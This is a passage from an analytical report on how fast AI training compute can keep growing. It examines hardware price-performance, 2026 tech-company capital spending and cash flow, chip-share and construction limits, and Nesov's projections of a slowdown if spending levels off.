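| Better transistors | 3× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon in one GPU | 2× | 8% |

Dally didn't give a total for the new instructions, so the 13× comes from dividing 5,000 by the other four factors. It is close to the 12.5× on his slides from three years earlier, Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). These are Nvidia's own figures for peak speed, and they don't account for price. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to this way of measuring progress because it mixes number formats. The highest growth rate they found at a fixed 16 bits was 73% a year, while Nvidia's figures imply up to 138%.

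Shorter numbers save so much energy because a multiplier has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length cuts the energy to about a quarter. Only two halvings are left between four bits and one, and each makes rounding errors worse. Nvidia already needs special techniques to make four bits accurate enough. Its format stores a shared scale factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up four and a half bits, and it clips the few largest values to represent the rest more precisely. Dally also described storing numbers as logarithms, which would reduce the largest rounding error in his example from 13% to 9% and make multiplication take little energy. Logarithmic numbers aren't widely used because the usual format is almost as good. Improvements like these could still help, but they are small compared with a 32-fold gain.

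The gain from better instructions is nearly exhausted. On an early GPU, fetching an instruction and its data took about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Since 2017 a single instruction has been able to carry out 128 operations, which spreads that overhead over far more work. Dally puts the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so eliminating it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

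Skipping zeros doubles the peak speed only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Many training runs can't use this speedup, so most estimates of price-performance leave it out.

Chipmakers can repeat the last item in the table by putting more silicon in each package. But a GPU with twice as much silicon also costs more to make, so speed per dollar rises much less than speed. Better packaging can reduce costs indirectly, because smaller pieces of silicon are less likely to contain a defect and faster connections raise utilization. Blackwell benefits mainly from the connections, since each of its two pieces is about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print.

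Transistors are the one source that drove decades of improvement under Moore's law, but their threefold gain in 12 years is less than 10% a year. Dally calculated that gain from performance per watt, so it doesn't show whether transistors became cheaper. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast of AI progress, compares Nvidia's A100 with the H100 that followed about three years later. Transistor density rose by only 50%, and buyers paid more per transistor, whereas under Moore's law the price used to fall. Part of that price was Nvidia's profit, so manufacturing costs may have risen less or even fallen.

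The latest generation followed the same pattern. Between Dally's two talks, the total gain grew from 1,000-fold to 5,000-fold. Changes in number formats doubled the speed, the second piece of silicon doubled it again, and better transistors added only about a fifth. A developer that trains in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers therefore gets little improvement except from more silicon, which it has to pay for.

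### Memory, software and physical limits

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew 9% a year and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data) per dollar grew 8%, compared with 41% for 16-bit arithmetic. If this continues, chips will spend more time waiting for data unless developers find ways to do more arithmetic on each piece of data fetched. The computation a dollar buys in practice could then grow more slowly than peak performance per dollar.

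Better software has the opposite effect. According to Dally, the H100's results on the MLPerf benchmarks improved two and a half to three times within six months of its first tests, on the same hardware. Measures based on peak speed capture none of this gain, but it counts as higher utilization, which can't go above 100%.

The laws of physics probably allow much larger gains. *GATE* assumes that an H100 provides about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year for each dollar of its price, and sets the eventual maximum at 10²³, 100,000 times higher. Hardware would take 44 years to reach that maximum at 30% growth a year, and 29 years at 49%. The maximum is based on an assumed limit of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule and electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. It doesn't include a separate estimate of chip manufacturing costs, and *GATE* warns that other bottlenecks could come first. The price per transistor suggests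 that manufacturing may be one of them.

### Does hardware progress depend on rising budgets?

All of these rates come from years when the chip market was growing. If progress depends on that growth, it would slow after budgets levelled off, and a forecast based on these rates would be too high.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that hardware progress needs growing investment. The economists added up the research spending of semiconductor firms and their equipment suppliers, then divided it by the average wage of college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could hire. This measure of research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling every two years. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting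 industry-wide research put the increase in effort between 8-fold and 26-fold. The early data may miss some research, which would exaggerate the decline, although the economists took care to include once-important firms such as Fairchild.

These figures can give a rough idea of what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Suppose research gets harder because of the progress already made, and not simply as time passes. The 18-fold decline then works out at about 13% for each doubling of transistor counts. Moore's law corresponds to continuous growth of 0.35 a year, so with constant effort:

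growth rate after t years = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068t)

On this calculation, the growth rate would fall to 0.21 after ten years, and transistor counts would then be doubling every 3.3 years instead of every two. Over the decade they would grow about 14-fold instead of 33-fold.

The effect of demand on hardware is easier to see in AI chips. Dally said that Nvidia designed its 2012 GPUs for graphics and scientific computing. The company added 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and the shorter formats as the market for deep learning grew. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider AI's demand for computing the main driver of recent GPU progress. They point out that the B300 has very few circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use, because Nvidia prioritized AI.

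However, spending on chip research could keep growing even if spending on training levelled off. Companies also buy AI chips to run models for their customers, and the wider industry sells processors for phones, cars and games. Sales could cover the cost of new designs even if the market stopped growing. Dally said that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. If each person-year cost $500,000, a generous assumption, the total would be $1.5 billion, or 2.5% of what buyers spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. New factories cost far more, and chipmakers have less reason to build them when they don't expect sales to grow.

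History also gives some reason to doubt that demand has a strong effect. GPU price-performance was already improving by about a third each year between 2006 and 2021, when spending on AI was far smaller. From early 2023 to late 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, yet performance per dollar improved by only about 40% a year, even counting the GB300's 4-bit speed. If higher spending quickly sped up progress, the rate of improvement should have risen much more.

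Three years may be too short to see the effect, because companies begin designing chips and building factories years before the first sales. Higher prices during the boom may also have hidden some technical progress. For the same reasons, a levelling-off in spending might barely change price-performance in the first few years, when chips already under development would still be coming to market. The effect on research would come later and, over a decade, could plausibly slow the improvement to less than 30% a year.

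## What could stop spending on training from growing?

Spending on training could stop growing for lack of money, chips or time to build, but none of these has stopped it yet. The clearest limit is that leading AI developers have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the industry, which they can do only until they use most of the world's AI chips. At recent rates, they would reach that point in roughly three to six years. Keeping up the pace after that would require the whole industry's spending to nearly triple every year. Growth could also slow sooner, because several of the largest technology companies now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

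### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued in a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, that training compute would soon grow more slowly. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and they gave three reasons why such growth couldn't last. Training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large runs caused data congestion between processors. They wrote that developers almost certainly couldn't manage all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace. They thought the slowdown might already have begun.

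They correctly predicted a slowdown, but it was mild. Their description of GPT-3 is consistent with a 600,000-fold rise in training compute since AlexNet, or about 5.7× a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute grew 4.2× a year. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, four or five times what Grok 4 used.

Even at the slower rate, compute grew another 1,600-fold, and developers overcame all three obstacles. Companies kept paying as the cost of the largest run rose about 250-fold. Chipmakers greatly increased their output, and engineers learned to run much larger clusters. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster of 25,000 chips, and xAI built one of more than 100,000 for Grok 3.

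In 2018, AI Impacts estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, which pointed to a similar limit. At that pace, the cost would have risen from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero in late 2017 to $1 trillion by 2023 or 2024. Nobody was going to spend that much on one experiment, so costs had to grow more slowly, and Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. We can infer from limits like these that a growth rate won't last, but not how much slower the next one will be.

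### What companies are spending now

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres (capital expenditure, or capex) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier, and 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with Microsoft's quarterly result from 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report.

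| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion |

Only part of this money pays for training. The companies also buy chips to serve their customers, and Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Total capex can also understate growth in chip spending. Microsoft's capex grew only 30%, but its spending on short-lived assets, mainly processors, nearly doubled as their share of the total rose from half to about three quarters.

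TrendForce, a market research firm, tracks a wider group that adds Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October 2026 it forecast that these nine companies would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

TrendForce has repeatedly raised its forecasts of capital spending. *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) covered the same companies except ByteDance, and implied that their spending would grow by only about a quarter in 2026. By May, *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the total for all nine companies at $830 billion. Forecasts of this kind have been too low for at least a year, which is a reason to be cautious about predictions that spending will soon peak.

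However, rising prices account for a growing part of the increase in spending. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60% because complete servers and scarce components had become more expensive and some suppliers wanted payment in advance. Neither higher prices nor advance payments give buyers more computing power. TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to rise by almost 36% in 2027 and their total value by more than 90%, so the average server would cost about 41% more. Part of that increase comes from more powerful machines and part from higher memory prices.

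TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that contract prices for server memory will rise about 270% in 2026, and that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the cloud companies' capex that year and 68% in 2027. Applied to the October totals, these shares leave about $510 billion for everything else in 2026 and $490 billion in 2027. Spending on memory and flash would therefore rise by slightly more than the increase in capex, although TrendForce expects the supply of memory for servers and AI chips to grow by only 27%. The exact split is unreliable because the forecasts were made two months apart, but it shows how capex could rise 60% in a year while the computing power that companies add grows much less.

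### Who pays

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for new data centres out of the cash their businesses produced. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, is now shrinking quickly. By Fitzgerald's count, it was $62 billion for the four American companies together over the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier.

Amazon is now spending more on property and equipment than it earns in cash from its operations. Over twelve months, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29% more than in the year before, while its purchases of property and equipment rose about 82%, to roughly $211 billion (Amazon, 2026). Its free cash flow fell from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion.

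Alphabet and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, compared with plus $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta plans a new class of non-voting shares, partly to support future investment. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and its inventory of TPU systems for sale. According to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive.

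Investors are gaining more say over how fast spending can grow. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, about $270 billion more than their forecasts for 2026. Their current free cash flow would cover less than a quarter of the increase. The rest, about $200 billion, would have to come from higher earnings, savings, borrowing or new shares.

So far investors have complained about the spending but still funded it. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June and expects its capex to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its stock fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it announced its third-quarter results, partly because of weak growth in search advertising and not only because of AI spending.

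Some forecasts have also come down. Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026) reports that in November the investor Stephanie Link said companies might spend $3–4 trillion on data centres by 2030, instead of the $7 trillion previously projected. If the nine companies that TrendForce follows spend $1.5 trillion in 2027, Link's range leaves only about $0.5–0.8 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, so spending would have to fall sharply after 2027. However, the two figures don't cover exactly the same things, and Link offered hers only as a possibility.

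Current demand suggests that companies aren't building far more than customers want. Thoelcke reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has sold nearly all of its capacity through 2027, and that rental prices for older chips rose 30–50% in one quarter. Oracle renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. The first signs of overbuilding would probably be falling rents and idle chips. The current risk is that investors lose patience before the revenue arrives.

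### How long leading developers can outgrow the industry

A developer can increase its computing power faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how long this can continue. It starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in use if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

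Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI's spending is consistent with this estimate. It reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, when it had an average of roughly a million H100-equivalents. That works out to about $1.70 an hour for each, which is a believable price. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million and xAI 600,000–700,000, so the three companies together had 20–30% of the world's working AI compute.

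Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier laboratories' share is harder to estimate because the companies also use their chips for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations. Epoch AI guesses that the laboratories use about half of the companies' compute, or 15% of the world total. The five leading developers together therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

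OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. As an example, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and that both growth rates continue. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year. In the table, the world's initial compute is set to 100.

| Years from the start | World's AI compute | Top two developers' compute | Their share |
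|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% |

Epoch AI rounds the last figure to about 80%. The share would reach 100% after 5.6 years, but growth would have to slow before then because other companies also need chips.

The example may be too generous, because it assumes that the world's compute keeps tripling every year. Epoch AI notes that the big cloud companies were increasing capex by about 70% a year and that chips were becoming about 30% more cost-effective, which together give growth of only 2.2× a year. If the top two kept growing 4× a year while the industry grew 2.2×, they would be using all of the world's compute in 2.7 years. Capex has since grown faster than 70%, but more expensive memory offsets some of that. The top two would also reach the limit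 sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expanded at the same rate.

Once the leading developers can't gain a larger share of the industry's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. For compute to keep growing 4× a year while price-performance improves 1.4× a year, the industry's spending would have to grow 2.9× a year. Epoch AI says more cautiously that spending would have to more than double each year, and suggests $1 trillion as a starting point for AI capex in 2027. If spending grew 2.9× a year from there, it would reach $2.9 trillion in 2028, $8 trillion in 2029 and $23 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of what the world economy now produces in a year.

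A developer's largest training run could keep growing for somewhat longer than its total compute, because final runs use only part of that total. In an analysis of construction times, Epoch AI estimates that training compute could grow 5× a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of their chips. But they also need chips for experiments and for serving the customers whose payments fund the next run.

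Epoch AI describes its estimates of each developer's compute as tentative, particularly for Google and Meta. Errors in these estimates would change when the limit is reached, but there would still be a limit. If the leading developers' true share were 40% instead of 20%, the headroom would run out in a little over three years instead of five and a half at the example's growth rates.

### Waiting for data centres and chip factories

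Larger investments also take longer to produce results. Epoch AI estimates this lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, based on what takes a developer longest to obtain at each scale of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| GPUs of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
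| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times matter because investors don't know how much a larger model will earn. Epoch AI expects them to increase spending perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see how each increase pays off before committing to the next. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so investors have to wait longer each time to see the results. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch AI gives a figure of eight months per tenfold increase, and it considers four months plausible.

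Epoch AI's example starts with OpenAI's compute in mid-2025, which was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year. If that rate continued, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth of compute around 2030. If lead times lengthen, it would get there around 2035. The increase is less than a hundredfold, but the delays accumulate as the projects get larger.

This slowdown hadn't appeared in OpenAI's budget by 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple what it spent in 2025. Companies are also less inclined to wait for results than the argument assumes. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald, and to another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that hadn't started. These multiyear agreements cover equipment, capacity and energy, and they make an abrupt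 halt less likely because companies have already promised much of the money.

Construction delays have had some effect on spending. Microsoft cut its capex forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The head of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, says electricity, permits and skilled labour are limits.

Developers can shorten some of these delays. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas most projects of that size take one to two years. A company can apply for permits before it has the funding, and robots or AI systems might eventually speed up design and building. Chip production is harder to speed up. Even upgrading a factory requires specialised equipment that takes 12–18 months to arrive, and a new factory takes years to build and bring to full production. Faster data-centre construction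 would therefore help only while factories could supply enough chips.

Governments could also restrict scaling. One of the three major proposals in the US Congress for regulating frontier AI would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but none of the three had passed as of early December 2026, according to Transformer.

### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Part of the growth in spending per run has come from running chips for longer, and this will probably end soon. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer could get a better model by the same date by starting later with better chips and training methods.

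A simple calculation gives the limit. Suppose a developer has to finish on a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods after it starts. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make the same compute 3× as useful each year, and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35×. Together they improve 4.05× a year. A run that lasts T years has to start T years before the deadline, with technology that is worse by a factor of 4.05ᵀ:

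useful compute ∝ T / 4.05ᵀ

A longer run increases the numerator linearly and the denominator exponentially, so the fraction is largest at T = 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). That matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

If training time keeps growing 1.4× a year, the longest runs would last about seven and a half months at the end of 2026 and reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The limit would be lower if algorithms improved faster. At 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be only 5.7 months, and developers might need to shorten their runs.

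If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Growth in the cost of a run would fall from 3.5× to 2.5× a year, since longer runs cost more. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. With chip speed rising 1.41× a year, the number of chips per run would have to grow about 3.5× a year instead of 2.5×, which would use up the supply of chips sooner. Developers can also add newly bought chips during a run, which weakens the assumption that a run has to finish on the hardware it started with, but runs that start later would still benefit from better algorithms.

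### Could revenue or economic growth remove the limits?

Revenue is growing fast at some AI developers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. If revenue kept growing as fast as computing costs, developers wouldn't need investors to accept ever larger losses.

For spending on training to keep growing, revenue would soon have to reach unprecedented levels. If Anthropic's revenue grew 2.9× a year from $45 billion, it would pass $1 trillion in about three years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, pointed out in October that no business has ever had revenue of $1 trillion. He thinks Amazon may have two such businesses, but in the next five to ten years. One developer could grow this fast for a while by winning customers from its rivals, but the whole industry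 couldn't grow that way.

Cloud companies' revenue is growing more slowly. Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% in the year to the third quarter, and the company projects growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Growth of 40% could eventually support spending that rises at a similar rate, but not spending that nearly triples every year.

Epoch AI argues that this would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. If AI systems could do much of the work people do now, building more of them would raise output, and the extra output could pay for more chips. In *GATE*, an economic model of automation, the optimal immediate investment in AI is $25 trillion, roughly what 2.9× annual growth would require in 2030.

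Epoch AI calls that result dubious, mainly because real investors don't know what returns to expect and could lose enormous sums. When OpenAI's Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. By 2026, $7 trillion was a forecast for data-centre spending up to 2030. Opinions about what is affordable can therefore change quickly, but no economy has yet grown fast enough to support the spending in *GATE*. Even if early returns convinced investors, they would have to wait years for new chip factories.

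## If spending levelled off, would training compute double every two years?

If developers stopped increasing spending on their largest training runs and hardware kept improving at its recent pace, training compute would double about every two years, compared with every five to six months recently. The two-year figure is most accurate for runs on newly built clusters. A developer's total computing power could grow at a different rate for several years, and the compute used in its largest runs could grow faster than hardware improves for a while if the developer reassigned chips from other work.

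Training compute is spending multiplied by computation per dollar. With h as the yearly growth factor of price-performance and s as that of spending, and with utilization and number formats unchanged,

doubling time = ln 2 / (ln h + ln s)

At constant spending, s is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If price-performance grows 1.4× a year, near the middle of recent estimates, training compute doubles every 0.693 / 0.336 = 2.06 years.

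| Price-performance | Spending | Growth in training compute | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× a year | Flat | 1.30× a year | 2.6 years | 14× |
| 1.4× a year | Flat | 1.40× a year | 2.1 years | 29× |
| 1.49× a year | Flat | 1.49× a year | 1.7 years | 54× |
| 1.4× a year | Up 3% a year | 1.44× a year | 1.9 years | 39× |
| 1.4× a year | Up 20% a year | 1.68× a year | 1.3 years | 180× |
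| 1.4× a year | Up 50% a year | 2.10× a year | 0.9 years | 1,700× |

Spending that grew 3% a year would shorten the doubling time by only two months. Spending would have to rise 43% a year for compute to double every year. "Flat" spending means flat after inflation. If the budget were fixed in ordinary dollars and inflation were 3%, the doubling time would be 2.3 years.

The larger hardware's share of past growth, the less compute growth would slow if spending levelled off. If hardware supplied a quarter of the growth, the doubling time would become four times as long. A drop from 5× a year to 1.4× would make it 4.8 times as long.

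### Nesov's projection

In *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) applied this reasoning to the clusters that developers use to train their largest models. The speeds in the table are for 16-bit arithmetic, and the costs cover whole systems, not just chips.

| Year | Training system | Peak speed | Cost | Training compute it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Not given | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
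| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 | Projected | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Speed grows about 160-fold in the first four years, or 3.55× a year, while cost grows 2.35× a year from 2024. Nesov considered $140 billion for one system in 2028 borderline plausible. At the same pace, a system would cost $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable. If spending levelled off, growth would fall to the 1.4× a year that comes from price-performance.

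From 2022 to 2028, speed grows about 2,000-fold on this path, which is 11 doublings in six years. At 2.06 years each, another 11 doublings would take more than 22 years, until about 2050. The result is fairly sensitive to the hardware rate. The second 2,000-fold increase would take 29 years at 1.3× a year and 19 years at 1.49×. An earlier, shorter version of the argument in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* put the costs at $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030, and assumed that price-performance grew 2.2× every two years. On those figures, scaling slowed by a factor of 3.3, compared with 3.7 in the essay.

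The largest data centres have so far kept up with the projection. Nesov's 2026 system is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, and Colossus 2 already has the capacity of 1.5 million. Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. If Nesov's figures refer to the end of each year, his projection passes through 3.9 million at the end of 2027, close to Hyperion's capacity. But it reaches about 15 million by the end of 2028, four times what Hyperion is planned to have.

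The size of the largest site is only a rough guide to the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that developers could build smaller data centres in different regions and coordinate them as one cluster. Developers may also share a site. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

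Nesov doubted the 2028 figure. Replying to readers of the essay, he wrote that there wasn't yet enough talk of 5-gigawatt (GW) sites, which is about the power the $140 billion system would need. He thought 2 GW sites were more likely in 2028, followed by 5 GW sites between 2029 and 2031. His newer forecast of pretraining compute, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), is based on how much power a leading developer might have, and assumes 8-bit arithmetic, three months of training and 40% utilization.

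| Year of model | Power used for pretraining | Developer's total power | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1–2 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 3–4 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 10 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 17 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 28 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 40 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The totals are for the end of the previous year, since a developer trains a model before releasing it. Compute grows 3.9× a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2× a year from 2028 to 2031, which still doubles it about every ten months. The slowdown is much milder than a fall to 1.4× a year because spending keeps rising in this forecast. The developer's power quadruples in the three years to the end of 2030, and a gigawatt of newer chips costs somewhat more than a gigawatt of older ones. So even the best-known argument for a two-year doubling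 time now implies that growth would not slow to that pace until after 2031, if at all. These figures are one forecaster's guesses, based partly on industry estimates, and those for later years are much less certain than those for 2026.

Spending $140 billion on one system also looks less extreme than it did in 2025, because it is less than a tenth of the $1.5 trillion that TrendForce expects nine companies to spend on long-lived assets in 2027. This affects when spending might level off, but not how fast compute would grow afterward.

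### Does chip production give a faster rate?

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* objected that dividing growth into spending and price-performance mixes technical progress with things like chipmakers' profits. The commenter proposed a division based on what factories can make:

training compute = computing speed per mm² of chip × chip area produced × share of chips used in the run × training time

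For the next three years, the commenter expected speed per area to grow 1.35× a year, production of AI chips 1.65× and the share of chips used in the largest run 1.5×. Multiplied together, these give about 3.3× a year, close to Nesov's 3.55×. Some of that growth can't last. AI chips used only 5–10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them, so production could expand quickly by taking over lines now serving other customers. After that, production could grow only as fast as TSMC built factories. The share of chips used in one run would also stop rising.

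The commenter's best guess for growth after the slowdown was 1.3× a year in production and 1.2× a year in speed per area, or 1.56× a year combined. At that rate, training compute would double every 1.6 years instead of every 2.1.

This doesn't show that compute would grow faster at constant spending. If a given area of chip costs the same each year, producing 1.3× as much means spending 1.3× as much. At constant spending, compute would grow by only the remaining 1.2× a year, doubling every 3.8 years. For compute to grow 1.56× a year on a flat budget, the cost of each square millimetre would have to fall by 23% a year. Nesov expected no such fall, because the silicon wafers that chips are cut from are getting more complicated to produce.

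The two sides eventually agreed on about 1.55× a year, but that figure assumed that spending would grow. Nesov compared the largest investment projects of the dot-com boom, which cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, with the roughly $80 billion a year that large technology companies could afford 25 years later. By analogy, the leading AI companies of 2050 might invest three times as much each year as the largest projects of 2027–2029 cost. If a training system could use two years of that investment, it would cost $840 billion, six times as much as the $140 billion system of 2028. The second 2,000-fold increase would then come around 2045, five years earlier than at constant spending.

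A factor of two in that sixfold increase is a one-time gain from letting a system absorb two years of investment instead of one. The remaining threefold growth in budgets is only 5% a year, which would make compute double every 1.8 years. However, Nesov's comparison is out of date. Amazon alone expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, and using that figure instead of $80 billion gives budget growth of about 9% a year since the dot-com boom. With price-performance improving 1.4× a year, compute would then double every 1.6 years. Both estimates compare the peaks of two investment booms, which is weak evidence about what happens after a boom ends.

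Nesov was describing a scenario in which AI makes no transformative advance before 2045, which he couldn't rule out but didn't particularly expect. In that scenario, he pictured spending contracting painfully in the early 2030s, with some AI companies going bankrupt, and then growing faster from a lower level. During the contraction, compute for the largest runs might not double in two years, or might even shrink. If a developer cut its spending by 29% in one year, that would cancel a year of 1.4× hardware progress.

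### What falling chip prices could add

Nvidia makes large profits on its AI chips, and weaker demand or stronger competition could force it to lower its prices. Developers would then get more computation for the same money even if the chips did not improve. One reader of Nesov's essay expected this to make data centres that use Nvidia chips 30–60% cheaper by 2030.

Nesov replied with an extreme case. He put the full cost of a system with 100,000 H100s at about $49,000 per chip, of which about $34,000 was the server. If 90% of the server's price were profit and all that profit disappeared, the system would cost about 62% less. He calculated that a maximum saving of about 60% would take 2.8 years off the 22.5 needed for the second 2,000-fold increase.

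The saving is small because it happens only once. If a system's cost falls by a fraction m, each dollar buys 1 / (1 − m) times as much computation, and the time saved is

ln(1 / (1 − m)) / ln 1.4 years

For m = 0.6 this comes to 2.7 years, close to Nesov's figure. In a later reply he estimated that Nvidia's profit was only about 25% of the full cost of a data centre, including the building, power supply and other equipment. Removing that profit would save about ten months.

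Another commenter in the discussion gave profits a larger role, forecasting that price-performance would grow about 1.4× a year until 2045. In this forecast, computing speed per area improves 1.25× a year and area per dollar about 1.1× a year. The 1.1× combines manufacturing gains of about 5% a year with a one-time fourfold gain from Nvidia's shrinking profits. A fourfold gain might be possible for the chip alone, if three quarters of its price were profit. But if that profit is only a quarter of the cost of the data centre, removing it raises computation per dollar by a third. Without any gain from shrinking profits, the commenter's other figures imply that price-performance grows 1.31× a year and doubles about every 2.5 years.

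The timing of the fall in prices matters more than its total size. If prices fell before spending levelled off, they would speed up growth while it was already fast and leave less room for further falls later. If they fell because spending had levelled off, they would partly offset the slowdown. Spreading a 25% saving over five years would raise growth from 1.4× to about 1.48× a year, and compute would double every 1.8 years until prices stopped falling. Google would benefit less, since it already trains on its own TPUs.

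### Why a developer's fleet would slow differently

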